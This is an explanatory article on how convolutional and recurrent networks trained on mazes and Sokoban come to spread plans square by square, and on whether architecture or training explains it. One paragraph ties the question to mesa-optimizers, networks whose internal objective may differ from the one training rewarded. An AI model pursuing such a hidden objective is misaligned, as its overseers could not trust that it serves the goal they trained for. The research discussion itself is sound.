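# Convolution, recurrence and the local spreading of plans in maze and Sokoban networks

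## Convolution, recurrence and the spreading pattern in question

Researchers study how small neural networks trained to solve mazes or play Sokoban arrive at a plan. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled board onto marked squares. In several of these networks, the plan grows across the board over many rounds of computation. A short piece of route appears beside the goal or a box, and each later round adds an adjacent square until the pieces join. Some researchers take this growth as a sign that training produced a search algorithm inside the network. A rival explanation is that a plan that spreads square by square may simply be the easiest thing for these networks to learn, because their layers are built to pass information mostly between nearby squares and apply the same small rule repeatedly.

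### Convolution, recurrence and attention

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, the weights. In a convolutional layer the input is a grid, for instance one number for each square of a board. The layer computes a new number for every square from the old numbers on that square and its immediate neighbours. The block of weights that it uses for this is the kernel, and it usually covers 3×3 squares. Suppose that a 1 marks each square that a route has already reached and a 0 marks the rest. Here is one square with its eight neighbours, and beside it a kernel:

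```
  values         kernel
 0  0  1        0  1  0
 1  0  0        1  1  1
 0  1  0        0  1  0
```

The layer multiplies each value by the weight in the same place and adds the nine products. The marks to the left of and below the middle square contribute 1 each. The mark in the top right corner is multiplied by 0 and contributes nothing. The sum, 2, becomes the new value of the middle square, which held 0 before, so the mark has spread to it.

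Most networks keep many such grids, called channels, each the size of the board. One channel might hold the marks and another the walls. The kernel then has a 3×3 block for each channel, and the layer adds the results. If the block for the wall channel has −5 in its centre, and the middle square above is a wall, the total is 2 − 5 = −3. Networks then apply a simple fixed function to the sum. If that function raises everything below 0 to 0 and lowers everything above 1 to 1, this wall square ends up at 0 and the mark does not enter it. Training sets the weights, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each channel represents.

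The layer uses the same kernel at every square, so it processes a local pattern the same way anywhere on the board. This weight sharing in space also reduces the number of weights. A 3×3 convolution from 32 channels to 32 channels needs 9 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 weights, whatever the size of the board. A fully connected layer, in which every number in one state feeds every number in the next, would need about ten million for a 10×10 board with the same channels.

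A recurrent network shares weights across time by repeatedly feeding its state back through the same weights. Its depth isn't fixed, so users can run it for more rounds on problems harder than those in its training data. With 3×3 kernels, however, each convolution carries information only one square further.

An architecture that shares weights in these ways makes some solutions more likely than others before training begins. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, call this preference an inductive bias. Many solutions may fit the training data equally well, and an inductive bias leads the learner to one of them for reasons other than the data. It can come from the architecture or the training procedure. In their classification, a fully connected layer has a very weak bias because any input can affect any output. Convolution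 has two stronger biases, that nearby things interact and that the same rule applies everywhere. Recurrence adds the assumption that the same rule applies at every step.

The Sokoban network under debate combines convolution and recurrence in a unit called a ConvLSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent unit with a stored memory and a set of gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much to pass on. In a ConvLSTM, the memory is a stack of channels and the unit computes its gates by convolution, so each square has its own memory and gates, but all squares share the same kernels. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) stacked several of these units to make the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The version that later researchers studied, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs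 through the whole stack three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Each layer has its own weights, which it reuses at every tick and every move, and the memory carries over from one move to the next.

Attention, the central operation of the transformers behind today's language models, has no distance limit. Each position computes a score for every other position from the contents of both, then takes in a mixture of the other positions' contents weighted by those scores. One corner of a board can therefore receive information from the opposite corner in a single layer. However, according to *Grid-to-Graph* (2021), a transformer layer's computation grows quadratically with the number of squares, while a convolutional layer's grows linearly.

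### The two puzzles and the classical way to solve a maze

In the maze task, *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses images of mazes with white corridors, black walls, and a green and a red square marking the two ends. For every pixel, the network must output whether that pixel lies on the shortest path between the ends, and a maze counts as solved only if every pixel is right. The maze generator starts from a grid of closed cells and breaks a wall only to enter a cell for the first time, so exactly one route without backtracking joins any two cells. The network trains on 50,000 mazes paired with their finished solutions, without the steps that lead to them.

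Sokoban is harder because mistakes can be permanent. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. Guez and colleagues used 10×10 levels with four boxes and trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries moves and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The network received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for each box that reached a target, −1 for each box that left one, and a small penalty for each step. The method was model-free, meaning the network had no separate component for simulating moves and no built-in procedure for comparing plans.

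For mazes there is a standard textbook method, breadth-first search. It starts at one end, marks that square 0, marks every open neighbour 1, marks their unmarked open neighbours 2, and continues ring by ring:

```
 0   1   2   3   4
 #   #   #   #   5
10   9   8   7   6
```

The number on a square is its path distance from the start, meaning how many legal moves it takes to get there around the walls (#). The bottom left square has a path distance of 10, although its grid distance, straight through the wall, is 2. The front is the moving edge between marked and unmarked squares. When the front reaches the other end of the maze, following the numbers back down to the start gives a shortest path.

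### Two readings of the front

Something that looks like this front appears in trained networks. In the Sokoban network, Bush, Chung and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) decoded routes that lengthen forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) found kernels in the same network that extend a route one square at a time. Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, 2026) trained neural cellular automata, which are grids where one learned rule repeatedly updates each cell using only that cell and its neighbours. On mazes, activity spread along several paths at once, and waves then travelled back from the dead ends and cleared them. In the recurrent maze solver of *NeuralSolver* (2024), the right move appeared only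 after the state around the player had stopped changing.

A similar pattern appears in one dimension. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained a recurrent network to compute running sums modulo two along a string of bits. In the example they plotted, the network settled the bits progressively from the start of the string to the end.

On one reading, the networks learned to search during training. To search here means to generate possible future states, follow them using a model of the moves, and compare the results to choose a plan. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem until the two halves meet, with many parts of the plan extended in parallel.

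The other reading is that the architecture made local spreading the easiest thing to learn. Etcheverry and colleagues lean towards this explanation for their own automata, attributing the visible, step-by-step dynamics to the fact that information can pass only between neighbouring cells. A spreading front alone doesn't show which reading is right, because moves in a maze or on a Sokoban board go from one square to the next, so a genuine search would also spread locally. Bush and colleagues chose to look for plans square by square partly because moves are local and partly because the ConvLSTM's memory has the same layout as the board.

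The answer matters to people who study mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that pursue an objective through internal search or optimization. Their objective could differ from the one that training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues present the Sokoban network as an existing example, and how much we can learn from it about other kinds of network depends on how much of its search-like behaviour came from convolution.

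The claim that the architecture produces the spreading pattern is too coarse to test unless the pattern's features are divided into those the architecture forces, those it favours and those that training adds. A feature is forced if it holds for every setting of the weights, including random ones. For example, a mark in a strictly local network cannot jump across the board. A feature is favoured if the network could solve the task without it, but training produces it more readily than the alternatives. Extending a route by the same step at every tick may be one such feature. A feature is learned if it appears only with training, and training on a different task would have produced something else. Examples include a route stopping at walls or following the direction in which a box can move.

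Local updates alone are not enough to solve a maze. In *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), an automaton with a plain 3×3 neighbourhood almost never produced a complete path on 30×30 mazes, while the automata of Etcheverry and colleagues, with a neighbourhood of the same size, solved most mazes on a 30×30 benchmark. The two systems had the same limit on distance per update but differed in training and other design choices.

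### The case for crediting training

Guez and colleagues called convolution and the LSTM "weak but common inductive biases" and relied on ordinary reinforcement learning to produce the ability to plan. They were comparing their network with ones whose designers had built the structure of a planning algorithm into the architecture, such as a search tree or an explicit simulation of future moves. A ConvLSTM is generic by comparison. Battaglia and colleagues consider convolution's biases substantial, but the two views are compatible because Battaglia and colleagues compare convolution with a fully connected layer, which has almost no such biases.

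The results partly support Guez and colleagues. The value iteration network, one of the specialized architectures compared with the DRC, repeatedly applies a local update to the value of each square, so it has something close to a spreading front built in. On a simple 32×32 navigation task it learned fastest, solving 80% of levels after a million steps of experience against 30% for DRC(3,3), though the DRC later did slightly better. On Sokoban it solved only 56% of levels after a billion steps, while the DRC solved 99%. Built-in spreading evidently could not replace whatever the DRC had learned, although the value iteration network was also far smaller, with about 63,000 weights against two million.

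Other results from the same experiments also suggest that the architecture matters. When the researchers replaced the ConvLSTMs with ordinary LSTMs, keeping three layers, three ticks and a similar number of weights, the score after a billion steps fell to 74%. After 20 million steps, the ordinary LSTM scored 5% and the DRC 80%. Extra computing time before the first move raised the DRC's score on harder levels by about five percentage points, but the researchers found no such gain for the simpler LSTM. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary LSTM received the board compressed into 200 numbers, which may have lost information. Guez and colleagues concluded that a recurrent state laid out in space contributed significantly to the results.

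Each layer of the DRC also has a shortcut that lets information cross the board faster than the kernel's short reach allows. It takes the average and maximum of every channel over the whole board and feeds a summary back to all squares. Without the shortcut, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same final score. The shortcut means that the DRC is not strictly local, so an inability to send information further cannot entirely explain why its plans spread slowly.

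Their claim that the network plans was about its behaviour. They tested whether it coped with unfamiliar levels, learned from little data and improved with more time to compute, and they deliberately avoided defining planning by a network's inner workings. A network could pass all of these tests whether or not a front spreads across its channels.

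## How far and how cheaply a shared local rule can spread information

Each 3×3 convolution carries information only one square further, so a network made only of such convolutions can spread information only a limited distance. This limit is the clearest case of a feature that the architecture forces, but it explains less about mazes than one might expect because it doesn't account for walls.

### The propagation limit

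The radius r of a kernel is the number of squares it covers on each side of its middle square, so a 3×3 kernel has radius 1 and an 11×11 kernel has radius 5. After t convolutions, the state of a square depends only on inputs within grid distance r × t, where a diagonal step counts as one because the kernel includes the corner squares.

The proof is by induction on t, the number of convolutions. Before the first convolution, the state of a square is just its own input, at distance 0, so the claim holds for t = 0. Suppose that after t convolutions, the state of each square depends only on inputs at most r × t away. The next convolution computes the new state of a square from the states of squares at most r away, so the new state depends only on inputs at most r + r × t = r × (t + 1) away. The claim therefore holds for every t.

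Operations that work on one square at a time, such as multiplying its memory by a gate, do not extend the reach, and neither does feeding the board in again at every round. The proof never uses the values of the weights, so the limit holds in an untrained network too. It does not use weight sharing either, so a network with a different 3×3 kernel at every square and in every layer would have the same limit. The proof gives only a maximum speed. A trained network can pass information on more slowly, for instance by taking several rounds to mark each new square, and the limit would not explain that slower pace.

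Several common components get round the limit. A larger kernel raises r. A strided layer computes an output only for, say, every second square, so a 3×3 kernel applied to the smaller grid spans twice the distance on the original board, and each further halving doubles the span again. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee, Parisotto and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the value iteration network's designers used this approach in a hierarchical version, which plans on a shrunken map first. Pooling over the whole board, as in the DRC's shortcut, reaches every square in one step, though an average or a maximum does not by itself record where a value came from. Dense layers and attention let any square affect any other within a single layer. Attention can also join known stretches of path, so that their length doubles with each layer.

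### Grid distance and path distance

Here a player at P wants to reach the goal G. Each number is the path distance from G, and P is at 15.

```
 P  14  13  12  11  10   9
 #   #   #   #   #   #   8
 #   #   #   #   #   #   7
 G   1   2   3   4   5   6
```

The grid distance between P and G is only 3, straight up through two wall squares. With 3×3 kernels, the goal therefore cannot affect the player's square before step 3, but from then on it can, because the architecture allows a signal to pass straight through the wall. A breadth-first front spreading from the goal along the corridor arrives at step 15. A front that is blocked by walls but also spreads diagonally, which the moves do not allow, would cut two corners and arrive at step 13. The arrival time therefore depends on the rule the weights encode, and the propagation limit in this example only excludes steps 1 and 2.

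The limit allows a network to compute a correct answer at P before the front arrives. The far end of the corridor is 6 squares from P in grid distance, so after six convolutions the state of P can depend on every square of this board. A network with enough channels could copy the map towards P and work out the route there, nine steps before the front arrives. The gap grows with the size of the board. On a 15×15 board, 14 convolutions can bring the whole map to any square, while a corridor that winds back and forth across the board can take 126 moves to walk. If a trained network still advances one legal move at a time, it is using one of several methods that the limit allows.

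A convolutional network's ability to avoid routing through walls comes from its weights. Lee and colleagues point out that a value iteration network applies the same model of moves at every square, including walls, so the model cannot mark a wall as impassable. When they inspected a trained network, they found that it worked around this by assigning a large negative reward to every wall square, which gives any route through a wall a low value.

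Other systems represent the walls by which units they connect. In a graph neural network, every node updates its state at each round from the nodes it shares an edge with. If the nodes are the open squares and the edges are the legal moves, the induction applies along the edges, and after t rounds a node depends only on nodes at most t moves away. In the example, G could not affect P before step 15 even with random weights. Ponulak and Hopfield (2012), in *Rapid, parallel path planning by propagating wavefronts of spiking neural activity*, simulated a brain-like version of this. Each cell in their model responds to one place, and as a simulated animal explores, cells for neighbouring places form connections. A wave then spreads from the target, passing through each cell once and changing the connections so that they point back to the target. The animal follows these connections to the target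 by the shortest route. Nobody trained the network to find paths, and the wave stays in the corridors because exploration never linked places on opposite sides of a wall.

A front spreading through a graph of legal moves has to bend round walls, whereas a convolutional network learns to produce the same behaviour.

### Weights, examples and gradient descent

The argument for crediting the architecture depends on more than a limit on how fast information can spread. It also depends on a local spreading rule being the simplest solution available. "Simplest" can mean that the rule has the fewest weights, takes the fewest training examples to learn, or is the easiest to reach by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error.

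A shared kernel needs far fewer weights than a dense, or fully connected, layer for two reasons, locality and sharing. A layer with a separate kernel for each square tells them apart:

| One layer, 10×10 board, 32 channels | Weights |
|---|---|
| 3×3 kernel shared by all squares | 9,216 |
| Separate 3×3 kernel for each square | 921,600 |
| Dense layer | 10,240,000 |
| Standard attention layer | 4,096 |

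Restricting the dense layer to a 3×3 neighbourhood cuts its weights by a factor of about 11, and sharing the kernel across positions cuts them by another factor of 100. Recurrence reuses one kernel of 9,216 weights for all 15 rounds, whereas separate kernels would need 138,240. But attention, which has no distance limit, needs only 4,096 weights, in four 32×32 blocks that all positions share. Sharing can therefore keep the weight count low without locality, so a low count by itself gives no reason to expect local spreading. Convolution's advantage over attention here is that its neighbourhoods are built in, whereas an attention layer has to learn which squares are adjacent.

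Theorists have also estimated how many examples each kind of layer needs. In *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds* (2019), the estimate for a convolutional layer grows with the kernel size and the number of channels but does not depend on the input size. The estimate for a fully connected layer grows with the number of neurons. The estimate for a local layer is nearly the same whether or not it shares its weights, so the analysis does not capture any benefit of sharing. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (2024) does find that shared local, unshared local and fully connected networks need different numbers of examples.

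*Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) proves that convolutional networks can learn to recognise short local patterns in time polynomial in the input size. Local networks without weight sharing can do so too, so locality is enough for this task and weight sharing adds no further benefit. These theorems cover tasks where the relevant evidence sits in one small patch. In a maze, the evidence lies along the whole corridor, so a claim about mazes needs a theory of repeated local steps.

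### Algorithmic alignment

In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed such a theory. They treat a network as a set of n modules, such as the small trainable function that combines two nodes' states in a graph network. An algorithm fits the network if the network can run it by having each module compute one piece. Let C be the number of examples needed to learn the hardest piece to a given accuracy. The network then aligns with the algorithm at any value M of at least n × C, so M can be small only if there are few pieces and each is easy to learn.

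Their main example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths, which repeats one update:

```
distance[k][u] = minimum over v of ( distance[k−1][v] + cost(v, u) )
```

Here distance[k][u] is the length of the best route from the start to u that takes at most k moves. If every move costs 1, the result is the same distances as in breadth-first search. A graph network already repeats its update over all nodes and all rounds, so its module only has to learn a sum and a minimum. A multilayer perceptron, a stack of dense layers, would have to learn the entire loop.

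Xu and colleagues prove that about M examples are enough for a network that aligns at value M, under conditions that ordinary training does not meet. They assume that the modules are trained one after another, each with the correct intermediate answers, and that small changes in the data cause only limited changes in what a module learns. All the maze and Sokoban studies instead train the whole network at once from final answers, a case Xu and colleagues left to future work. The theorem gives only a sufficient number of examples. For one simple task that compares all pairs among ℓ objects, the perceptron's bound is larger than the graph network's by a factor of order ℓ², but this does not prove that the perceptron needs more examples.

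Their experiments, which did use ordinary training, agree with the prediction. On a shortest-path game with hidden costs, they made sure every network fitted its training data perfectly, so differences on new data reflected generalization. Only graph networks with at least four rounds did well. Textbook Bellman-Ford takes seven rounds, yet networks with four rounds scored 94%, close to the 95% scored with seven. Xu and colleagues explain this by a faster variant of the algorithm that the network also aligns with. A trained network that aligns with an algorithm therefore does not necessarily carry it out one step per round.

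The graph networks in these experiments joined every pair of objects, so information could cross the whole graph in one round. The results support the idea that networks learn a simple repeated update more readily than a whole loop, but they don't show whether the update will be local. A later paper from the same line of work, *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022), notes that the proven reduction in the number of examples needed holds in an idealized theory of extremely wide networks, and that this has not led to easy generalization in practice.

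Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, obtained a stronger result by building more of the algorithm into the network. Their graph network takes the minimum over neighbours by design, and its training penalizes every non-zero weight. They prove that if the total of error and penalty on a small, hand-picked set of graphs is close enough to its minimum, such a network carries out Bellman-Ford on graphs of any size, with a proportionally small error. In this setting, Bellman-Ford is the solution with the fewest non-zero weights, and ten are enough for two rounds with two-layer modules.

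Gradient descent did not find this solution without help. With a penalty on the size of the weights, the trained network reached a test error of 0.006, and without one the error was 0.288. When Nerem and colleagues ran each two-round network three times in a row on graphs with 1,000 nodes, the error was 0.004 with the penalty and 0.095 without it. Both networks had the same architecture and training examples, so plain training can reach a different solution from the one with the fewest weights. *MINAR* (2026), which traced the working parts of similar networks, found that the weights of the Bellman-Ford circuit came to generalize later in training than the full model did. It also found that a model had learned a shortcut for breadth-first search, based on the shortest path distance.

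### A breadth-first rule written by hand

Convolutional networks can certainly express the textbook method. Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023), in *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, wrote the weights for it by hand. Their automaton is a single 3×3 convolution that runs repeatedly, and it finds the shortest path between a source S and a target T. On this 5×5 maze, the two are 2 squares apart through a wall and 6 moves apart by corridor:

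```
 S  .  .  .  #
 #  #  .  #  #
 T  .  .  .  .
 #  #  #  .  #
 .  .  .  .  #
```

One channel holds a flood from S, another holds a flood from T, and a third, called age, counts the rounds since a flood reached each square. In every round, for each flood, each square adds up the flood values on itself and its four adjacent squares, adds 1 if it is the source of that flood, and subtracts 6 if it is a wall. Its new value for that flood is 1 if the total is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The threshold formula printed in the paper also gives 1 for a total of exactly 0, which would flood every open square at once, but the accompanying description rules this out.

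All channels start at 0. In round 1 the floods appear on S and T. In round 2 the square to the right of S has a total of 1 and fills, and so does the square to the right of T. The wall below S also has a flooded neighbour, but its total is 1 − 6 = −5, so it stays dry. In round 3 each flood moves one more square to the right. In round 4 both reach the gap in the wall in the second row, and they also enter the dead ends beside it. The ages are now:

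```
 3  2  1  0  #
 #  #  0  #  #
 3  2  1  0  .
 #  #  #  .  #
 .  .  .  .  #
```

The flooding stops when the two floods overlap, and a further set of channels then extracts the path. The path starts at the square where both floods are present. A square joins the path if it is next to a path square and exactly one round older. The path grows up and down from the meeting point, which has age 0, to the squares with age 1, then to those with age 2, and reaches S and T after three rounds. Dead ends don't join the path because they are younger than the path squares next to them.

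The flooding layer has 189 weights, of which only 17 are non-zero. Changing the −6 for walls to 0 leaves the architecture the same but produces a wrong answer, because the floods then meet inside the wall between S and T in round 2. The front would still be smooth and move one square per round.

### What training found in the same architecture

Earle and colleagues then trained automata of this kind, starting from random weights, on 10,000 random 16×16 mazes with the correct paths as labels. The mazes were easy, with an average path of about 9 squares, and 32 rounds was ample time for information to cross the board.

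An automaton with 96 channels and 86,400 weights got every square right on 96% of new mazes, while a dense network with 16 million weights did so on 3%. The dense network scored far better on its training mazes, which suggests that it had partly memorized them. Sharing the kernel across rounds did not reduce accuracy. An automaton with 22,464 shared weights and one with 5.5 million unshared weights both reached 97%.

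Fewer weights did not make training more dependable. Earle and colleagues ran each setting five times, and several settings have averages and spreads that fit a mix of good runs and complete failures. For example, two runs at about 98% and three at 0% would produce the reported average of 39% and spread of 54 points. On this reading, 6 of 20 runs failed with shared weights and 3 of 20 without. This does not show that sharing harms training, because the counts are small and a setting with the same number of channels averaged 98% in another of the paper's comparisons. But the failures do show that gradient descent can often miss a solution that needs few weights.

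The trained automata also used a different algorithm from the one written by hand for the same kernel, although they did learn to spread a front, as the architecture would lead one to expect. As Earle and colleagues describe it, activity spread out from both ends and faded with distance. The network then strengthened the squares that connected source and target, and the others died away. This resembles the retreating waves in the automata of Etcheverry and colleagues more than the bookkeeping with ages.

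A comparison with graph networks makes it harder to predict from alignment alone what training will find. Earle and colleagues argue that the savings Xu and colleagues predict for graph networks should apply equally to cellular automata. They say a graph network should have the easier task, because it treats all neighbours alike by design, as the hand-written breadth-first rule does. Yet their graph networks completed at most 46% of the mazes. Earle and colleagues suggest that the learned method depends on knowing which side a signal came from. A graph network that received this information did no better, perhaps because it wasn't trained for long enough.

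A 32-layer graph network completed 15% of the mazes when edges joined all adjacent squares, so that it had to learn about walls from its input. The same network completed 40% when edges joined only adjacent open squares. Learning to account for walls is evidently a substantial part of the task for a network on a full grid.

Changing the training data also improved accuracy. Earle and colleagues kept altering the mazes during training to make them harder, which raised the average path length in the training set from 9 to 24 squares. With the same architecture, a 128-channel automaton's accuracy on 32×32 mazes, twice the training width, rose from 90% to 97%, on a scale where a blank answer scores 0.

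### Replacing the planning update with a generic one

Lee and colleagues tested how much of a planning algorithm needs to be built into a network. They started with the value iteration network, which updates each square in two steps. A convolution combines the neighbouring values and rewards into a score for every possible action, and the highest score becomes the square's new value. They kept the convolution and the recurrence but replaced the step that takes the maximum with an ordinary LSTM update. The repeated step of the resulting gated path planning network has no built-in actions or values. They gave this network fewer hidden units so that the two networks had a similar number of weights.

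Both networks had to output a move for every square of a 15×15 maze at once. The table gives the percentage of squares from which the moves led to the goal along a shortest path, for a player that moves in four directions.

| Rounds | Value iteration, 3×3 kernel | Gated, 3×3 kernel | Value iteration, 11×11 kernel | Gated, 11×11 kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.6 | 66.2 | 86.6 | 93.0 |
| 10 | 79.0 | 91.2 | 86.7 | 97.7 |
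| 15 | 91.3 | 95.3 | 87.6 | 98.8 |
| 20 | 93.4 | 97.4 | 85.5 | 99.2 |
| 30 | 71.2 | 97.6 | 86.4 | 98.8 |

The top row shows the propagation limit. Five rounds with a 3×3 kernel, plus the initial convolution, carry information 6 squares, less than half the width of the board. With an 11×11 kernel, five rounds reach across the whole board, and the gated network's score rises from 66% to 93%. Increasing the rounds from 5 to 20 raises the large-kernel score further, from 93% to 99%, even though information can already cross the board in five. Repetition must therefore contribute something besides reach, presumably the extra steps of computation.

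The generic update also learned faster. It first reached 90% after 3 passes through the training data, against 17 for value iteration, and it varied less between random starts. The gated network's lead was larger with less training data, although Lee and colleagues had expected the built-in algorithm to help when data was scarce. With 10,000 training mazes, the gated network scored 97.8% and the value iteration network 90.3%. With 100,000, they scored 99.9% and 97.3%. Lee and colleagues conclude that either the built-in algorithm does not help generalization or it makes the network so hard to train that any benefit disappears. On the navigation task of Guez and colleagues, however, the value iteration network learned faster than the DRC.

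A network evidently does not need value iteration built in to plan well in a maze. This experiment could not show whether it needs convolution and recurrence, because both networks had them. To simplify the programming, Lee and colleagues had the gated network's convolution produce only one number per square, so in each round a square received one number from its neighbourhood and the rest of its memory stayed local. A network would struggle to copy the map from square to square this way and solve the maze in one place. It could more easily pass on a running value, such as a distance to the goal, although Lee and colleagues did not examine what their trained network sent.

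## Maze-solving networks trained on images

If a network shares weights both in space, through convolution, and in time, through recurrence, we cannot tell from its results alone which kind of sharing matters. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared networks that differ only in whether they share weights in time. They trained both kinds of network on images of small mazes and tested them on larger ones.

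### Sharing weights in space and in time

Both networks consist mainly of residual blocks, which are short stacks of layers that add their result to their input and so only have to compute a change. Each block has four 3×3 convolutions. The recurrent network repeats one block, while the feed-forward network has a series of blocks with different weights. With one convolution before the blocks and three after them, a network with ten iterations or ten separate blocks has 44 layers. Both networks are convolutional throughout, so each layer applies the same weights at every position in the image, and the recurrent network also reuses its block's weights at every iteration.

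After training on 9×9 mazes, both kinds of network solved more than 97% of new mazes of that size. On 13×13 mazes, the recurrent networks did better at every depth. In the companion paper, *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained and tested on mazes of the same size and found almost no difference between the two kinds at any depth from 8 to 44 layers.

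The table shows the percentage of test mazes solved by networks trained on 9×9 mazes, combining results from both papers. Dilated kernels have gaps between their nine weights, so they cover a wider area without extra weights or layers.

| Test mazes | Layers | Kernels | Recurrent | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 20 | dilated | 95.2 | 95.0 |
| 13×13 | 20 | dilated | 33.6 | 19.7 |
| 13×13 | 36 | dilated | 50.5 | 26.5 |
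| 13×13 | 20 | ordinary | 12.7 | 7.9 |
| 13×13 | 44 | ordinary | 29.7 | 22.5 |

Sharing weights across iterations makes no measurable difference on mazes like those in the training data, but it helps on larger ones. A likely reason is that each block in a feed-forward network can learn a job specific to its position, while a recurrent network has to learn one step that makes progress every time it runs. The scoring may also account for part of the gap, because Schwarzschild and colleagues used each recurrent network's output from the iteration at which it was most confident, which isn't possible with a feed-forward network.

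Running the networks for more iterations helped more than sharing weights at a fixed depth did. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 mazes, and five extra iterations raised this to more than 70%.

Neither paper tested maze networks without spatial weight sharing. This sharing lets a network trained on 9×9 mazes accept a 13×13 maze, because one kernel can process an image of any size, whereas a dense layer has a fixed number of inputs. But it isn't enough to solve much larger mazes. In *NeuralSolver*, a feed-forward convolutional network trained on images 24 pixels wide solved no mazes in images 124 pixels wide, while most of the recurrent networks did well.

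Deeper networks seem to score higher because depth provides extra steps of computation as well as letting information travel further, as in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. In the companion paper, Schwarzschild and colleagues calculate that information can cross a 9×9 maze in 8 convolutions and a 13×13 maze in 12, yet accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers. These counts assume squares one pixel wide. They would roughly double at two pixels per square, the scale of later images of such mazes, but 20 layers would still be enough for 9×9 mazes. With dilated kernels, accuracy on 9×9 mazes rose from 75% at 8 layers to 95% at 20 for both kinds of network.

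The limit has a clearer effect on running sums, which Schwarzschild and colleagues also studied. The last sum depends on every bit, so with ordinary kernels the number of layers must grow in proportion to the string's length. Dilated kernels let networks with fewer than N layers fit strings of N bits.

### Why earlier networks lost their answer

More iterations can also make the output worse. In one example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the output after four iterations showed two routes leading from the red square. It was correct after the seventh and eighth, but then a few pixels flipped. On 9×9 mazes, extra iterations usually lowered accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point. But in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) report that the output often deteriorated when they ran networks far beyond their training range, a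 failure they call overthinking.

They suggest two causes. First, the earlier network received the maze only once, at the start, and then worked only from its own state. Because training leaves the block slightly imperfect, thousands of repetitions can distort or erase the record of the walls. Second, the network trained with a fixed number of iterations, so it could learn behaviour tied to a particular iteration, such as a step that happens only on the fifth.

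To address the first problem, Bansal and colleagues fed the maze back in at every iteration, which they call recall:

```
without recall:  state[t] = block( state[t−1] )
with recall:     state[t] = block( state[t−1], maze )
```

Before each run of the block, an extra convolution combines the state with a fresh copy of the maze, so damage to the state can no longer erase the maze.

For the second problem, they added a progressive loss, which trains the network to make progress from any state it might be in. With a limit of 30 iterations, they choose a random number n and run the block n times without using those iterations to adjust the weights. They then treat the result as a new starting state, run the block another k times, and penalize errors in the output. If n is 12 and k is 7, the network has to turn whatever state it reached after 12 iterations into a solution by the 19th. The full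 loss mixes this with the usual one:

```
loss = (1 − α) × loss after 30 iterations + α × progressive loss
```

The weight α is between 0 and 1. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every iteration, but it can still do different things at different iterations because its state can carry a count of them. Bansal and colleagues made such a count less useful by training from random points. If a front advances by the same rule at every iteration, this may therefore be partly a result of training.

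Their network trained only on 9×9 mazes but could solve mazes as large as 201×201. Etcheverry and colleagues retested it in 2026 and found that it solved 99.9% of 13×13 mazes after 100 iterations, 97.3% of 59×59 mazes after 1,000 and 74.0% of 201×201 mazes after 2,000. Their own cellular automata solved all the mazes at these sizes. The propagation limit cannot explain the network's failures on the largest mazes. Each iteration includes at least four 3×3 convolutions and each square is two pixels wide, so information can cross 201 squares in about 100 of the 2,000 iterations.

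The network may have needed more iterations than this measurement allowed. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) reports another set of tests in which the network ran for 3,000 iterations and solved all 100 mazes at every size tested, up to 99×99.

Success also varies between training runs. *NeuralSolver* reports that ten runs of the same design solved an average of 91% of mazes in the 124-pixel images, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Nine runs near 100% and one near 13% would produce these figures. Without the progressive loss, the average was 87% with a similar spread, so this comparison shows no clear benefit from that loss once the network has recall. NeuralSolver's own network, a convolutional LSTM that also receives the maze at every iteration, solved all the mazes in all ten runs without a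 progressive loss.

### Dead-end filling

The mazes in these experiments have no loops, so a solver doesn't have to compare the lengths of routes. It can use dead-end filling, which removes squares that cannot be on the route until only the route remains. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes the rule as discarding, at each step, every square that has only one remaining neighbour, except the start and the goal.

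In the maze on the left, S is the start and G the goal. On the right, each number is the round in which that square fills:

```
 S  .  .  .  .        S  .  .  2  1
 #  #  .  #  #        #  #  .  #  #
 .  .  .  .  G        7  8  .  .  G
 .  #  #  #  #        6  #  #  #  #
 .  .  .  .  .        5  4  3  2  1
```

S and G each have a single open neighbour, but the rule exempts them. The only other squares with a single open neighbour are the top right and bottom right corners, which fill in round 1. This leaves the squares to their left with one open neighbour each, so they fill in round 2. The filling in the top row then stops, because the next square still has two open neighbours, one towards S and one below. In the bottom row it continues along the corridor, then up the left side and back towards the middle. After round 8 it reaches the junction in the third row, which also has two open neighbours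 left. Nothing changes after that, and the unfilled squares are the route from S to G.

The fronts here start at dead ends and move towards the route, unlike a breadth-first front, which starts at one end of the route. The time they take depends on the side branches. The route in this maze is 6 moves long, but the longest branch takes 8 rounds to fill.

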